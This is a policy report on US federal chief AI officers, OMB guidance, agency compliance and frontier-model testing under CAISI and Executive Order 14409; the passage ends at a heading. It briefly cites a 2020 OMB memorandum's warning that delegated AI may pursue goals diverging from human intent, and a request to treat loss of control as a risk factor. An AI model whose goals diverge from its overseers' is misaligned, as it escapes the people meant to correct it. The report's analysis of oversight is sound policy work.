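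The officers' formal duties changed less than this suggests. Biden's order had already directed them to promote innovation as well as manage risk, and OMB kept the inventory, the waivers and most of the safeguards. The fact sheet still made CAIOs responsible for mitigating risks from higher-impact AI, but it added a statement of priorities from the people who judge the officers' performance.

*From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (2026), by the management scholars Denford, Dawson and Desouza, describes this as a move from "governance-led adoption" to "adoption-led governance". The scholars expect agencies to value CAIOs for getting systems into operation and removing bottlenecks, whereas the Biden administration valued them for building oversight. They also expect lawyers and other oversight officials to lose leverage, because an agency in a hurry will want them to help with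 deployment instead of setting its pace. These predictions are based on policy documents and the backgrounds of council members. The scholars didn't measure how any agency's decisions changed.

The CAIO is the only person who can waive a safeguard and the main person who can overrule a generous determination. An officer whose superiors count deployments seems to have a reason to grant the waiver and leave the determination alone. Combining promotion and oversight in one post made this conflict of interest possible from the beginning, and the 2025 change probably made it more likely.

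### Compliance since the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies and compared what they heard with the agencies' public inventories. The results were mixed:

| Agency | What it reported or changed around the deadline |
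|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Reported all practices in place for its one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards; its inventory showed no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
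| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the high-impact label from a records system; hadn't met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Removed the label from two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Did not reply, and had not posted updated inventories |

A partial government shutdown of more than 50 days may explain some of the Department of Homeland Security's delay. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, rejected that excuse because agencies had a year's notice. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that they had two years' notice of much of the list, which dates from Biden's memorandum of March 2024.

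Almost all this evidence comes from the agencies themselves, and it can be inconsistent. At NASA, a spokesperson described the safeguards as in place while the agency's inventory listed a review as incomplete. Nobody seems to have published a count of the high-impact uses across the government that meet all seven practices.

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the inventory's total at 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, including pilots, tools still in development and retired tools. Agencies labelled 445 of these uses, or about 12%, as high-impact. Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of those, nearly half.

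These numbers make it hard to tell how fast AI use is growing. Government Executive reports a 105% increase over 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives nearly 70%, apparently because the two outlets started from different totals for 2024. NASA alone reported 425 uses, up from 18, and a spokeswoman attributed the jump to broader reporting of research and development. The inventory also leaves out the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, which is by far the biggest buyer of AI. Denford and colleagues put Defense's AI contracts at $90 billion, against $197 million for Commerce.

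Waivers have been very rare. Agencies have to report them to OMB, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) asks for information about them alongside the inventory. FedScoop found that most agencies didn't mention waivers, and it named only one in use. The Energy Department's CAIO had waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department listed the tool as not high-impact, so it wouldn't have needed a waiver. Contractors run both Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, so the department appears to apply OMB's rules to at least some of the laboratories that the statutory definition of an agency leaves out.

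Agencies have an easier way to avoid the practices than seeking a waiver, so a low number of waivers doesn't necessarily mean they are applying them. If an official determines that a tool isn't high-impact, none of the practices apply and nobody has to show that following them would cause harm. FedScoop counted 110 uses on the presumed list that agencies had determined weren't high-impact, about one for every four labelled high-impact. The share of uses needing extra safeguards was also lower than the roughly 16% that agencies labelled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, though part of that drop is due to NASA's many research entries, almost none of which were high-impact.

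Many agencies relied on the principal-basis test. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher who analysed the inventory, called the test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on Biden's AI policies in the White House, thought it was also hard to apply, because most AI of this kind informs a human who then decides. She suggested it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

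Friedler's test would be simpler, but it would cover many tools that do very little, such as software that sorts a case file into date order. Some of the 110 determinations are probably right, but outsiders can't easily tell which, and the CAIO's power to overrule should matter most here. In the changes that FedScoop found around the deadline, however, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy Department removed labels rather than adding them. OPM's August memorandum, which classes most common hiring uses as generally not high-impact, will probably lead to more such determinations in the next inventory.

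FedScoop reviewed the compliance plans that agencies wrote in 2025 and found that most put their CAIOs in charge of tracking high-impact uses, but some had far more elaborate procedures than others for deciding which uses counted as high-impact.

### Who holds the post

GovCIO Media's directory, updated October 19, 2026, covers 25 departments, agencies and parts of agencies. It lists the chief AI officer as "Unknown" for six of them: Energy, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, Justice, the Social Security Administration, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of Homeland Security. Another seven have an acting officer: Health and Human Services, NASA, the National Science Foundation, State, Transportation, Veterans Affairs and the Office of Personnel Management. The National Archives has no named chief AI officer, and its chief information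 officer oversees AI.

A post listed as "unknown" may not be vacant. An agency must tell OMB within 30 days if the post becomes vacant or a new person takes it, but M-25-21 has no similar requirement to tell the public. At Homeland Security, the previous CAIO, who was also chief information officer, left in August 2026. A new acting chief information officer replaced him in that role, but GovCIO Media couldn't establish whether the successor was also the CAIO. Energy has a deputy CAIO, Helena Fu.

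There are gaps at the departments with the most high-impact AI uses. According to FedScoop, Veterans Affairs has the most, followed by Justice, Homeland Security and Energy. In October 2026, Veterans Affairs had an acting chief AI officer, and a trade publication could not identify one at the other three. Homeland Security's tools include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and match their faces against a database.

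The CAIO can't delegate the power to grant waivers, and OMB names no one else who can certify a pilot. If nobody holds the post, an agency that followed the rules strictly would have to apply every safeguard in full or wait. If an official had wrongly decided that a tool wasn't high-impact, that decision would stand because there would be no CAIO to overrule it.

Turnover has been high. CISA's first CAIO resigned after about six months, and an acting officer at the National Science Foundation left after nine months. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* studied 27 former CAIOs in October 2026, so at least that many had left by then, although the change of administration probably accounts for many of them. It found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. FedScoop, drawing on a GAO review, reported that by March 2025 the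 Small Business Administration had retired, paused or never deployed each of the 21 AI uses it had listed in 2024, partly to allow for the priorities of its new chief information and chief AI officers.

The most careful study of the officers is *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Stanford University and the Administrative Conference of the United States, an agency that studies how the government works. The researchers searched official websites for the chief AI officer at each of 266 agencies, looked up the officers' backgrounds in public sources, and interviewed some of them anonymously. Their data run to October 20, 2024, about seven months after the first memorandum.

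They found a named officer at 80 agencies, or 30%. Among the 35 largest the figure was 94%, so most of the missing names were at small agencies, which may have appointed someone without announcing it. Of the 80 officers:

- 89% already had another significant job, most often as chief information officer (29%) or chief data officer (15%)
- 56% had identifiable experience in technology outside government, but only a minority of these seemed to have worked in fields focused on AI
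- one came from outside government

GovCIO Media's directory suggests that CAIOs still commonly hold a second post. Of the 18 people it lists as CAIO, acting CAIO or the nearest equivalent, at least nine hold another senior technology or data post. Marco Peraza at the Federal Trade Commission is the chief super intelligence officer, chief data officer and acting chief information officer.

Whether this is a weakness depends on what the officer most needs. A chief information officer controls budgets and systems, and may be able to stop a bad project that a stand-alone CAIO with no staff couldn't. Parker favoured allowing the combination in 2023, and OMB permits it. But a chief information officer also has to run networks and deal with cyberattacks, and Wang and colleagues question whether such an officer can prioritise AI governance. The combination also weakens oversight, because a CAIO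 who also delivers the agency's technology may have to oversee AI tools they bought themselves.

Jules Polonetsky saw a similar post develop in industry as chief privacy officer at two internet companies in the early 2000s. He warned in Axios' *A chief privacy officer's view of CAIOs* (2024) that chief AI officers "can just be for show" unless agencies empower them.

Denford and colleagues compared the backgrounds of 17 members of the CAIO Council under Biden with those of nine under Trump, using a commercial directory, LinkedIn and government websites. The Trump members had more experience in cybersecurity and operations. The Biden members had a wider mix of backgrounds, including science, health, law and budgeting. 89% of the Trump members had their previous job in government, compared with 19% of the Biden members.

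That comparison is questionable because the scholars coded Biden's members by their job before joining the council, but Trump's by their current job. Almost everyone on the council works for the government, so if the 89% figure is based on current jobs, the method alone could explain most of the gap.

The lists of members look unreliable too. The nine Trump members include Jonathan Mayer, who had left the Justice Department by early 2025, according to GovCIO Media. They also include Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, although someone else has been the State Department's acting CAIO since January 2025. The Biden list has the same problem with Antony Blinken, Rubio's predecessor. Christopher Alvares, Agriculture's CAIO since 2023, appears only under Trump. Mangala Kuppa and Vijay Sharma, who still lead AI work at the Labor and Education departments, appear only under Biden. Since the officers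 of all the CFO Act agencies are supposed to be members, nine names can't be the full council. With only nine, each mistaken entry shifts the Trump percentages by 11 points.

The administration may well want people who can deploy AI quickly. The fact sheet and OMB's memorandum are much better evidence for that claim than the membership data.

### Money and staff

Wang and colleagues found that 65% of agencies hadn't specifically requested money for AI in their budget documents for fiscal year 2025. Uncertainty about that year's budget may have discouraged some. The agencies that did ask requested an average of $270,000 to support the CAIO's staff and operations, which might pay for one or two experienced people. The Pentagon was an exception, with a proposed $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer.

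Wang and colleagues read the 42 compliance plans agencies filed under Biden's memorandum. In two thirds of the plans, agencies identified barriers to using AI responsibly, most often limited resources, workforce and expertise, and technical infrastructure. Agencies reported in 25 plans that they were developing internal guidance on generative AI, but only nine detailed how they would put safeguards into practice.

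The 2025 cuts then removed some of the people agencies had recently hired. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* examines the effects of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting initiative. About a quarter of the government's AI-specific job listings dated from 2024 or later. Many of the people hired through those listings were still on probation when the cuts began in February 2025, which made them much easier to dismiss. The cuts also hit experienced technologists, including those at 18F, a small digital services team that the administration abolished.

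At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, argued that cuts had left his department without the staff or contract support to keep a human in the loop for AI tasks. "I think that's untenable in our industry or in government," he said (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back.

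Rojas did say that agents should have minimal privileges, and should run without a person only where the agency has a strong risk management framework, has analysed its networks and monitors them continuously. He is not the department's CAIO, and was one of several officials on the programme. Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop.

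Some of what Rojas proposed is compatible with M-25-21. The minimum practices apply only to high-impact AI, and even then OMB accepts that a human can't always approve an action in advance, for example when a safety mechanism has to respond immediately. But the agency must still provide suitable oversight, offer human review to people who appeal, and review the system periodically where feasible. Continuous monitoring of a network wouldn't reveal that a tool had scored a job applicant unfairly.

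Staff shortages are also a problem for OPM's approach to hiring, which depends on officials reviewing each applicant's record independently. If a hiring office had too few people for that and approved whatever the tool produced, the tool would become high-impact, and the office would need staff to test it, monitor it and hear appeals.

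## Why the post was limited to agencies' own use of AI

The limit was in place before the public could comment. OMB published a draft memorandum on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed his order, and the draft already applied only to AI that agencies developed, used or bought.

The law largely explains why OMB's memoranda cover only agencies' own use of AI, but not why no president gave the officers a wider job by some other route. Part of the explanation lies in the older posts that OMB had in mind and the work the drafters expected other officials to do.

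### What Congress let OMB do

One commenter on the draft doubted that OMB could even order an agency to stop using AI that broke the rules. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a response to public comments dated the same day as M-24-10, cites three sources of authority:

- the AI in Government Act, under which OMB must send agency heads a memorandum about their use of AI
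- the Advancing American AI Act, which lets OMB deal with other concerns about the appropriate use of AI and the protection of government data
- OMB's older power to set binding policy on how agencies manage information and information technology

All three are powers over agencies. The two acts appear as notes to the U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Director*, a section on the duties of OMB's director, and their wording is mostly narrow. The first act calls for policies on "Federal acquisition and use by agencies". It also calls for best practices for handling "any unintended consequence of the use of artificial intelligence". This broader phrase probably still refers to agencies' own use, because Congress titled the section "Guidance for agency use of artificial intelligence" and addressed the memorandum to agency heads. Taken alone, though, it could include a private chatbot helping someone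 to build a weapon.

The second act has an even broader-sounding catch-all, for "any other issue or concern determined to be relevant by the Director", but the same sentence limits it to ensuring appropriate use and protecting privacy and government information. The subsection containing it is about government contracts and data, and expires in December 2027.

Elsewhere in the same act, Congress seemed to use AI risk to mean problems with the systems that agencies were running. It ordered four pilot projects and wanted agencies to plan for unsuitable data, problems in training and testing, AI that didn't perform as designed, and outsiders manipulating or misusing the system.

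The legal explanation is strong for the memoranda. OMB could not have used these acts to make a company test a frontier model before releasing it. It could come closest through purchasing, because the second act also requires OMB to ensure that AI contracts consider how to secure algorithms and training data against misuse. That requirement affects developers only when they supply the government, and OMB left most of it to a separate memorandum on buying AI.

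OMB was less definite about the law when commenters asked it to cover federal grants. Some wanted the safeguards to apply to state and local governments that run federally funded programmes. In *Comments on OMB 2023 0020 Draft Guidance for Agency Use of AI* (2023), the Center for Democracy & Technology asked OMB to make CAIOs responsible for their agencies' grants for AI. OMB declined on the grounds that "the focus is on agencies' own use of AI", which it described as "consistent with" the two acts and Biden's order. It did not claim that the acts prohibited a wider rule, so it seems to have chosen a limit that the law supported but did not require. It also encouraged agencies to consider the safeguards when setting criteria for awarding grants.

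### The reasons for each exclusion

The exclusion of national security systems had a different origin. Some commenters feared that it would let an agency exempt an immigration or policing tool by giving it a trivial national security purpose. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked OMB to remove the "wholesale exemptions" for national security systems and intelligence agencies.

OMB replied that including national security systems would be "inappropriate" given the legal authorities behind the memorandum. It first cited Biden's order, in which he directed that the guidance "shall not apply" to AI used as a component of a national security system and reserved that subject for a separate memorandum. OMB also cited the Advancing American AI Act's exemptions for the intelligence agencies and, for inventories, the Defense Department.

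OMB's answer does not distinguish a decision by the president from some limits set by Congress. The section of the AI in Government Act that requires the memorandum has no exception for national security systems, so Biden could probably have let OMB cover at least some of them, such as those at the Defense Department. Trump's revocation of Biden's order ended the instruction to exclude these systems, but OMB kept the exclusion in M-25-21 and wrote that they "are governed through other policy". Trump's 2020 order had contained a similar exclusion.

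The November 2023 draft excluded only one other type of agency work, the regulation of AI outside government. OMB added three more exclusions in the final version and didn't explain them in its response to comments.

| What the rules leave out | Reason OMB gave | Who set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies' and people's own use of AI | The memorandum regulates agencies' use | Congress, in the two acts |
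| National security systems | Biden's order reserved them for a separate memorandum | The president; OMB kept the limit in 2025 |
| Intelligence agencies' inventories | The Advancing American AI Act doesn't apply to them | Congress |
| Rules for AI outside government | None in 2024; in 2025, a reference to other guidance | OMB, following the acts' focus on agency use |
| Assessments of AI whose provider is an enforcement target | The AI is the target, not the agency's tool | OMB |
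| Test methods for general use | None, only examples | OMB |
| Basic and applied research | None | OMB |

An agency that runs a model to test it is using AI in the ordinary sense, and so is a government scientist who does research with it. The acts would probably have let OMB cover both uses.

OMB probably excluded test methods because the safeguards are designed for tools that make decisions about people. A laboratory that tests a model for knowledge of pathogens has no rejected applicants who might appeal, and having to set up an appeals process first would only slow it down. The exclusion probably helps the government scientists who test dangerous models, though it looks like a gap if the CAIO rules are supposed to deal with such models.

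### Concrete uses and general capabilities

Commenters suggested many additions to OMB's lists of AI uses presumed to affect rights or safety, such as predicting where a crime will happen and any use of AI in healthcare. In deciding what to include, OMB considered whether a federal agency was likely to use AI in that way, whether the existing lists already covered the use, and whether it was "sufficiently discrete and concrete" for measures to reduce the risk.

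"AI helps somebody start a pandemic" would fail the first part of this test, however concrete it was, because it isn't something an agency is likely to do.

But the test can't be the main reason that frontier risks are missing, because OMB applied it to the lists of presumed uses, which matter only for AI that the memorandum already covers. Biden's order also described several frontier risks precisely enough to test for, such as a model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities automatically.

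OMB's answer to a different request suggests a better practical explanation. Some commenters wanted to merge the AI safeguards into FedRAMP, the government-wide programme for standardised security assessments of cloud services. OMB refused because its safeguards depend on context. It gave the example of a system that summarises text, which needs a very different assessment when an agency uses it to summarise news articles than when an agency uses it to review veterans' applications for benefits.

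This reasoning fits the harms OMB was worried about, but fits frontier models poorly. A model that can help an amateur make a weapon can do so whichever of the two jobs the agency has given it. One competent team could test for that ability and share the result with everyone. Officers at a hundred agencies would mostly repeat each other's work, and few would have the expertise. OMB never made this argument, but it is a good reason not to have every agency test frontier models.

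Workload was another reason to keep the post narrow. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2023) told OMB that the officers' planned duties were already "vast" and that one person or a small team might struggle with them. It also warned that the officers might be unable to prevent risky uses without clear authority over budgets or approvals. Many commenters thought agencies needed more time to implement the safeguards, and OMB moved the deadline from August to December 2024.

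### A post modelled on the chief information officer

Congress treated AI in government largely as a branch of information technology. Both acts are in the chapter of the U.S. Code that provides for agencies' chief information officers. Congress also told OMB to consult the councils of chief information officers and chief data officers about the AI inventories.

A chief information officer manages an agency's own computers and networks, and a chief data officer manages its data. The chief information officer at the Agriculture Department, for example, isn't responsible for the security of software that farmers buy. A chief AI officer designed on the same pattern wouldn't be responsible for models that private companies sell to the public.

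OMB moved closer to this pattern between the draft and the final memorandum. The draft required managing the agency's use of AI to be the officer's "primary role" at the largest agencies, while M-24-10 required only that it be "a primary role". The draft listed chief technology officers and chief data officers as examples of people who could take the job. The final version put chief information officers first on the list, and they became the most common holders of the post.

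CSET had asked that CAIOs at the largest agencies not hold another major technology job. Other commenters would have allowed a second job only until agencies could set up AI offices with their own leaders. OMB answered that agencies differ too much in size, mission, budget and expertise for tighter requirements. The Beeck Center (2023), another Georgetown group, wanted OMB to clarify where the new officers' responsibilities overlapped with those of executives for IT, data and cybersecurity. It also recommended building AI governance on the existing arrangements for data. These commenters disagreed about how separate the new post should be, but all compared it with other posts that run an agency's internal systems.

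The comparison explains why the limit would have seemed natural to everyone involved, but it doesn't show that the limit was necessary. M-24-10 did give the officers a little work beyond their agency's own use of AI, such as coordinating its part in bodies that set AI standards. OMB also added a duty that wasn't in the draft, to share information with officials "involved in the agency's major AI policymaking initiatives". This suggests OMB expected people other than the CAIO to lead much of an agency's AI policy.

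### The separate memorandum on private AI

Biden's order divided the work in a similar way. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris, 2023), a Congressional Research Service summary, lists leadership by federal agencies and regulation of industry as separate ways the order would guide AI. The CAIOs belonged to the first, and Biden made other officials responsible for the risks of dual-use foundation models.

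OMB had already separated private AI from government use of AI in November 2020, a month before Trump's order on "responsible officials". Its memorandum M-21-06, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), applies to AI "developed and deployed outside of the Federal government" and excludes government use, the subject of the later CAIO memoranda. Russell Vought, OMB's director at the time, later returned to the job and signed M-25-21, which has a footnote referring agencies that regulate private AI to his 2020 memorandum.

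The footnote refers agencies to M-21-06, which offers little help with frontier models. Vought wrote that it focuses on "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn to do specialised tasks in a particular field. Frontier models are general-purpose by definition. The memorandum doesn't forbid regulators to apply its principles to these models, but the principles weren't written for them.

Most of the advice is about restraint. Agencies should consider a new regulation only once they have decided that it is necessary. They should weigh its effect on innovation and avoid "a precautionary approach" that holds AI to an impossibly high standard. It isn't necessary, in Vought's view, to mitigate every foreseeable risk. He did recommend matching the strictness of regulation to the degree of risk, with tiers that include not regulating at all. (When commenters asked for risk tiers in the rules for agencies'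 own AI three years later, OMB turned them down.)

Two passages come closer to catastrophic risk. Vought asked regulators to be mindful of "possible malicious deployment and use of AI applications". In an appendix, he warned that when people delegate decisions to AI, the AI's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent". This is a recognisable, if mild, description of losing control of an AI system, but he proposed no particular measures to deal with it.

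M-21-06 doesn't seem to have led to much action. Trump ordered it in February 2019 with a deadline of 180 days, but it took almost 21 months, according to FedScoop. Agencies with regulatory powers had until May 2021 to send OMB a plan listing their legal authority over AI and any regulation they were considering. The Energy Department's public reply, also titled *M-21-06* (2021), states only that the department "has no information in response". One department's reply doesn't prove general neglect, but Wang and colleagues note that earlier assessments found weak and inconsistent implementation of several AI directives, including the order behind this memorandum.

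M-21-06 appears to still be in force, since GAO listed it among the sources of agencies' AI requirements in July 2025. OMB therefore formally has one memorandum for government AI and another for private AI, but neither makes anyone responsible for assessing the most capable general-purpose models.

M-21-06 also weakens the purely legal explanation. OMB issued it under an executive order, before Congress had passed either of the acts behind the CAIO memoranda. It went to every agency, including the independent regulators, and was entirely about private AI. OMB can evidently instruct agencies on private AI when a president asks it to, as long as the instructions concern how agencies use their existing powers.

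### Whether anyone asked for frontier risks

OMB's *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023) gave the public until December 5, 2023 to respond to the draft memorandum, and OMB received 208 submissions. In its summary, OMB reports requests to widen the memorandum to cover areas such as national security systems, grants, environmental harm and the rights of federal workers. It reports no requests for CAIOs to deal with frontier models that their agencies don't use, or with catastrophic risk in general. Because the summary groups comments by theme, it might have omitted an isolated request.

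CSET studies the security implications of new technology, but it didn't ask in its seven-page comment for CAIOs to cover frontier risks. It wanted the government to monitor how other countries, "friend and foe", were adopting AI, but didn't suggest giving that work to CAIOs.

The closest request came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its *FLI Response to OMB* (2024) asked OMB to add "loss of control from use of AI systems" to the risk factors for safety-impacting AI. It also welcomed the draft's rule that agencies shouldn't use AI unless the benefits meaningfully outweigh the risks, but asked OMB to support the rule with quantitative examples. The institute was concerned that an agency might look only at how likely a harm is, when a harm such as a bioweapon attack could be so destructive that even a low probability should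 outweigh a likely benefit. It wanted agencies to set their risk tolerance before they tested or adopted a system, with public comment and outside review, so that their standards wouldn't gradually slip.

The institute also asked for strong rules for defense and intelligence agencies, where it thought government AI could do the most harm, and for a single body to oversee AI governance across the government. These are the concerns of people who worry about catastrophe, but all its requests are about AI that the government itself uses or buys. The institute didn't propose that CAIOs oversee private developers.

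OMB may not have considered the letter. The institute published it on February 21, 2024, eleven weeks after the comment period closed, though it may have sent it to OMB earlier. Either way, M-24-10 does not list loss of control as a risk factor.

The lack of requests is only weak evidence that people thought CAIOs were the wrong officials for the job. OMB asked about matters such as the officers' seniority and the contents of the inventories, and most people answer the questions they get. Biden's order had also just set up separate work on dual-use models, so anyone worried about those had a more obvious place to comment. Without such requests, OMB probably never had to defend leaving frontier risks out, which may be why its response contains no argument on the point.

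### What a president could have added

OMB's statutory authority limits what OMB can put in its memoranda, but not what a president can ask of the same officials. Biden created the post in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), under the general authority that "the Constitution and the laws" give a president.

Biden used the same order to give the officers duties from outside OMB's AI guidance. OMB recorded in M-24-10 that these included agency responsibilities under his separate order on racial equity. He could also have added a sentence requiring, for example, the Energy Department's officer to report each year on how frontier models could threaten the power grid, whether or not the department used them.

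Such an instruction would have had to stay within each agency's existing authority. A president can't give the Education Department power over a model developer by assigning the department's CAIO a new task, and an officer who found a dangerous model could often only have reported it to someone else. But reporting and advising already make up most of a CAIO's job.

No such instruction seems to have followed. GAO's summary of the AI duties that applied to agencies generally in July 2025 includes keeping inventories, publishing AI strategies and having a chief AI officer, but nothing about catastrophic risk from models that agencies don't use.

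The post was deliberately limited to agencies' own use of AI, and the best explanation is a division of labour. Biden's order shows that its drafters had considered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and had decided who should work on them. They gave the chief AI officers the work that every agency had, managing its own AI. In 2025 Trump kept that job but revoked the order that had assigned the rest of the work.

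## Who was given the risks of frontier models instead

Biden's order covered chief AI officers in section 10 and the risks of dual-use foundation models in section 4. Section 4 gave most of the work on those risks to the departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security and didn't mention the officers. Trump has since moved much of that work to national security agencies and the AI companies, and he hasn't given the officers a part in it either.

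### Reporting and testing under Biden

Commerce had to require companies to report to the government if they were developing or intended to develop a dual-use foundation model. The reports had to cover the company's training plans, its protections against theft of the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests for dangerous abilities. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

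Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over private industry for national defense, so companies had to comply. But they only had to report, and the requirement didn't stop them from releasing a model that did badly in a test.

The Department of Energy had to build tools for testing whether a model could produce nuclear, biological, chemical or other threats. The Department of Homeland Security had to study how people might misuse AI to make such weapons. It also collected yearly assessments of AI's risks to critical infrastructure from the agencies responsible for each sector.

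Agencies finished at least some of the section 4 work. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) lists a Commerce report, ready within 270 days, on the risks and benefits of dual-use models whose weights are widely available.

The reporting duty ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some of the testing continued because it was based on separate agreements with the companies.

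### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

Commerce set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST shortly after Biden signed his order. The order didn't mention the institute, so revoking the order didn't abolish the institute. In June 2025 Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The institute couldn't demand access to a model, so it signed agreements with developers. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and didn't include every frontier developer.

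The second gap has since narrowed. In May 2026 Commerce signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that CAISI would evaluate models before deployment, and that the partnerships built on Biden-era agreements that officials had renegotiated under Trump. But CAISI, the government's main civilian tester of frontier models, still depends on the developers' consent.

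Nuclear risk is a partial exception to CAISI's role, because much of the expertise is at the Energy Department. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, according to a CSET blog post on preparing for frontier AI. CSET also wanted CAISI and the national laboratories to continue using classified data to test models for chemical and biological risks, under an agreement that Commerce and Energy made in 2024.

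A good reason to have the government do this kind of testing is that much of the relevant knowledge is secret, so a company can't easily judge whether an answer from its model would help somebody get past a difficult step in building a bomb. But the NNSA's partnership with Anthropic doesn't oblige other developers to submit their models.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump's main order on frontier models is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which he signed on June 2, 2026. Nearly all of it concerns cybersecurity.

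| Task | Who leads it | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the cyber defense of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 |
| Do the same for the Pentagon's systems | Secretary of war | July 2 |
| Issue binding cybersecurity directives to civilian agencies and widen access to AI tools for defense | Homeland Security, through CISA | July 2 |
| Form a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches | Treasury | July 2 |
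| Look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities | OMB | July 2 |
| Expand hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists | OPM | August 1 |
| Develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities | Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | August 1 |
| Design a voluntary framework for early access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 |
| Prioritise prosecuting people who use AI for computer crime | Attorney general | No date |

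Only the benchmark and the framework deal with what a developer does before releasing a model. The rest are mostly about preparing for attackers who already have a model.

The framework is supposed to work roughly like this. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". Agencies assess the model's cyber abilities against the classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA decides whether it qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". The government helps choose those partners, which might include critical infrastructure companies that want to fix their systems before attackers get a similar model.

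The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, which may be some time before the public release. During those 30 days, the agencies can look for ways people could misuse the model and use it to improve their own defenses.

Trump made the framework voluntary and added that nothing in that section of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The order has no instructions for cases where the government finds a serious danger and the developer wants to go ahead anyway. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wanted the final framework to set clear expectations for how companies would act on the findings (Rosen and O'Brien, *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*).

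CAISI, which had the most experience testing models for the civilian government, isn't named in the order. The three lead agencies have to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, so CAISI can probably contribute, but the NSA makes the decision.

#### What the order leaves undefined

Trump left the definition of a covered frontier model to the agencies. The order specifies only that the threshold depends on "advanced cyber capabilities", which makes the category narrower than Biden's dual-use foundation model. A model that could help an amateur make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would have met Biden's definition and could fall outside Trump's.

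How much this matters depends on whether dangerous abilities tend to appear in the same models. A model that is excellent at finding software flaws is probably strong in biology too, so a cyber threshold may catch most of the models that worry biosecurity experts. But the agencies would still examine those models mainly for their hacking ability. Bearman wanted them to also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities, and a model's ability to speed up AI research on its own.

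Another gap concerns models that a company uses internally. Joe O'Brien, a co-author of the IAPS collection, pointed out that developers first use their most capable models internally, often long before release, and may never release some of them. The order lets a developer ask about a model under development, but it ties the government's 30 days to a planned release, so a company that planned no release would have no obvious date to count back from. O'Brien called for the NSA to benchmark powerful internal models regardless of the company's plans for them.

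The Congressional Research Service raised more practical concerns. Major developers might decline to take part, or 30 days might be too short to find a problem. The agencies would also gather sensitive details about the models in one place, which could attract hackers. Trump expected agencies to pay for the work out of existing budgets, and the Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027.

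#### The August deadline

It is hard to judge what the agencies delivered by August 1 because the benchmark is classified and Trump didn't require them to publish the framework or announce that they had finished. They could have met the deadline without the public learning much about it.

The first batch of tasks was due on July 2. A week later, the Congressional Research Service explained the order and listed those tasks with their dates, but didn't report that any agency had completed one. It also still described the term "covered frontier model" as undefined.

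The administration has also dealt with a dangerous model outside the voluntary framework. The Congressional Research Service briefly mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, but doesn't explain the legal authority for this. The episode suggests that developers may have less freedom to refuse in practice than the order implies, at least when the risk is hacking. But because the intervention was improvised, other developers have little idea what would trigger another one.

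### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

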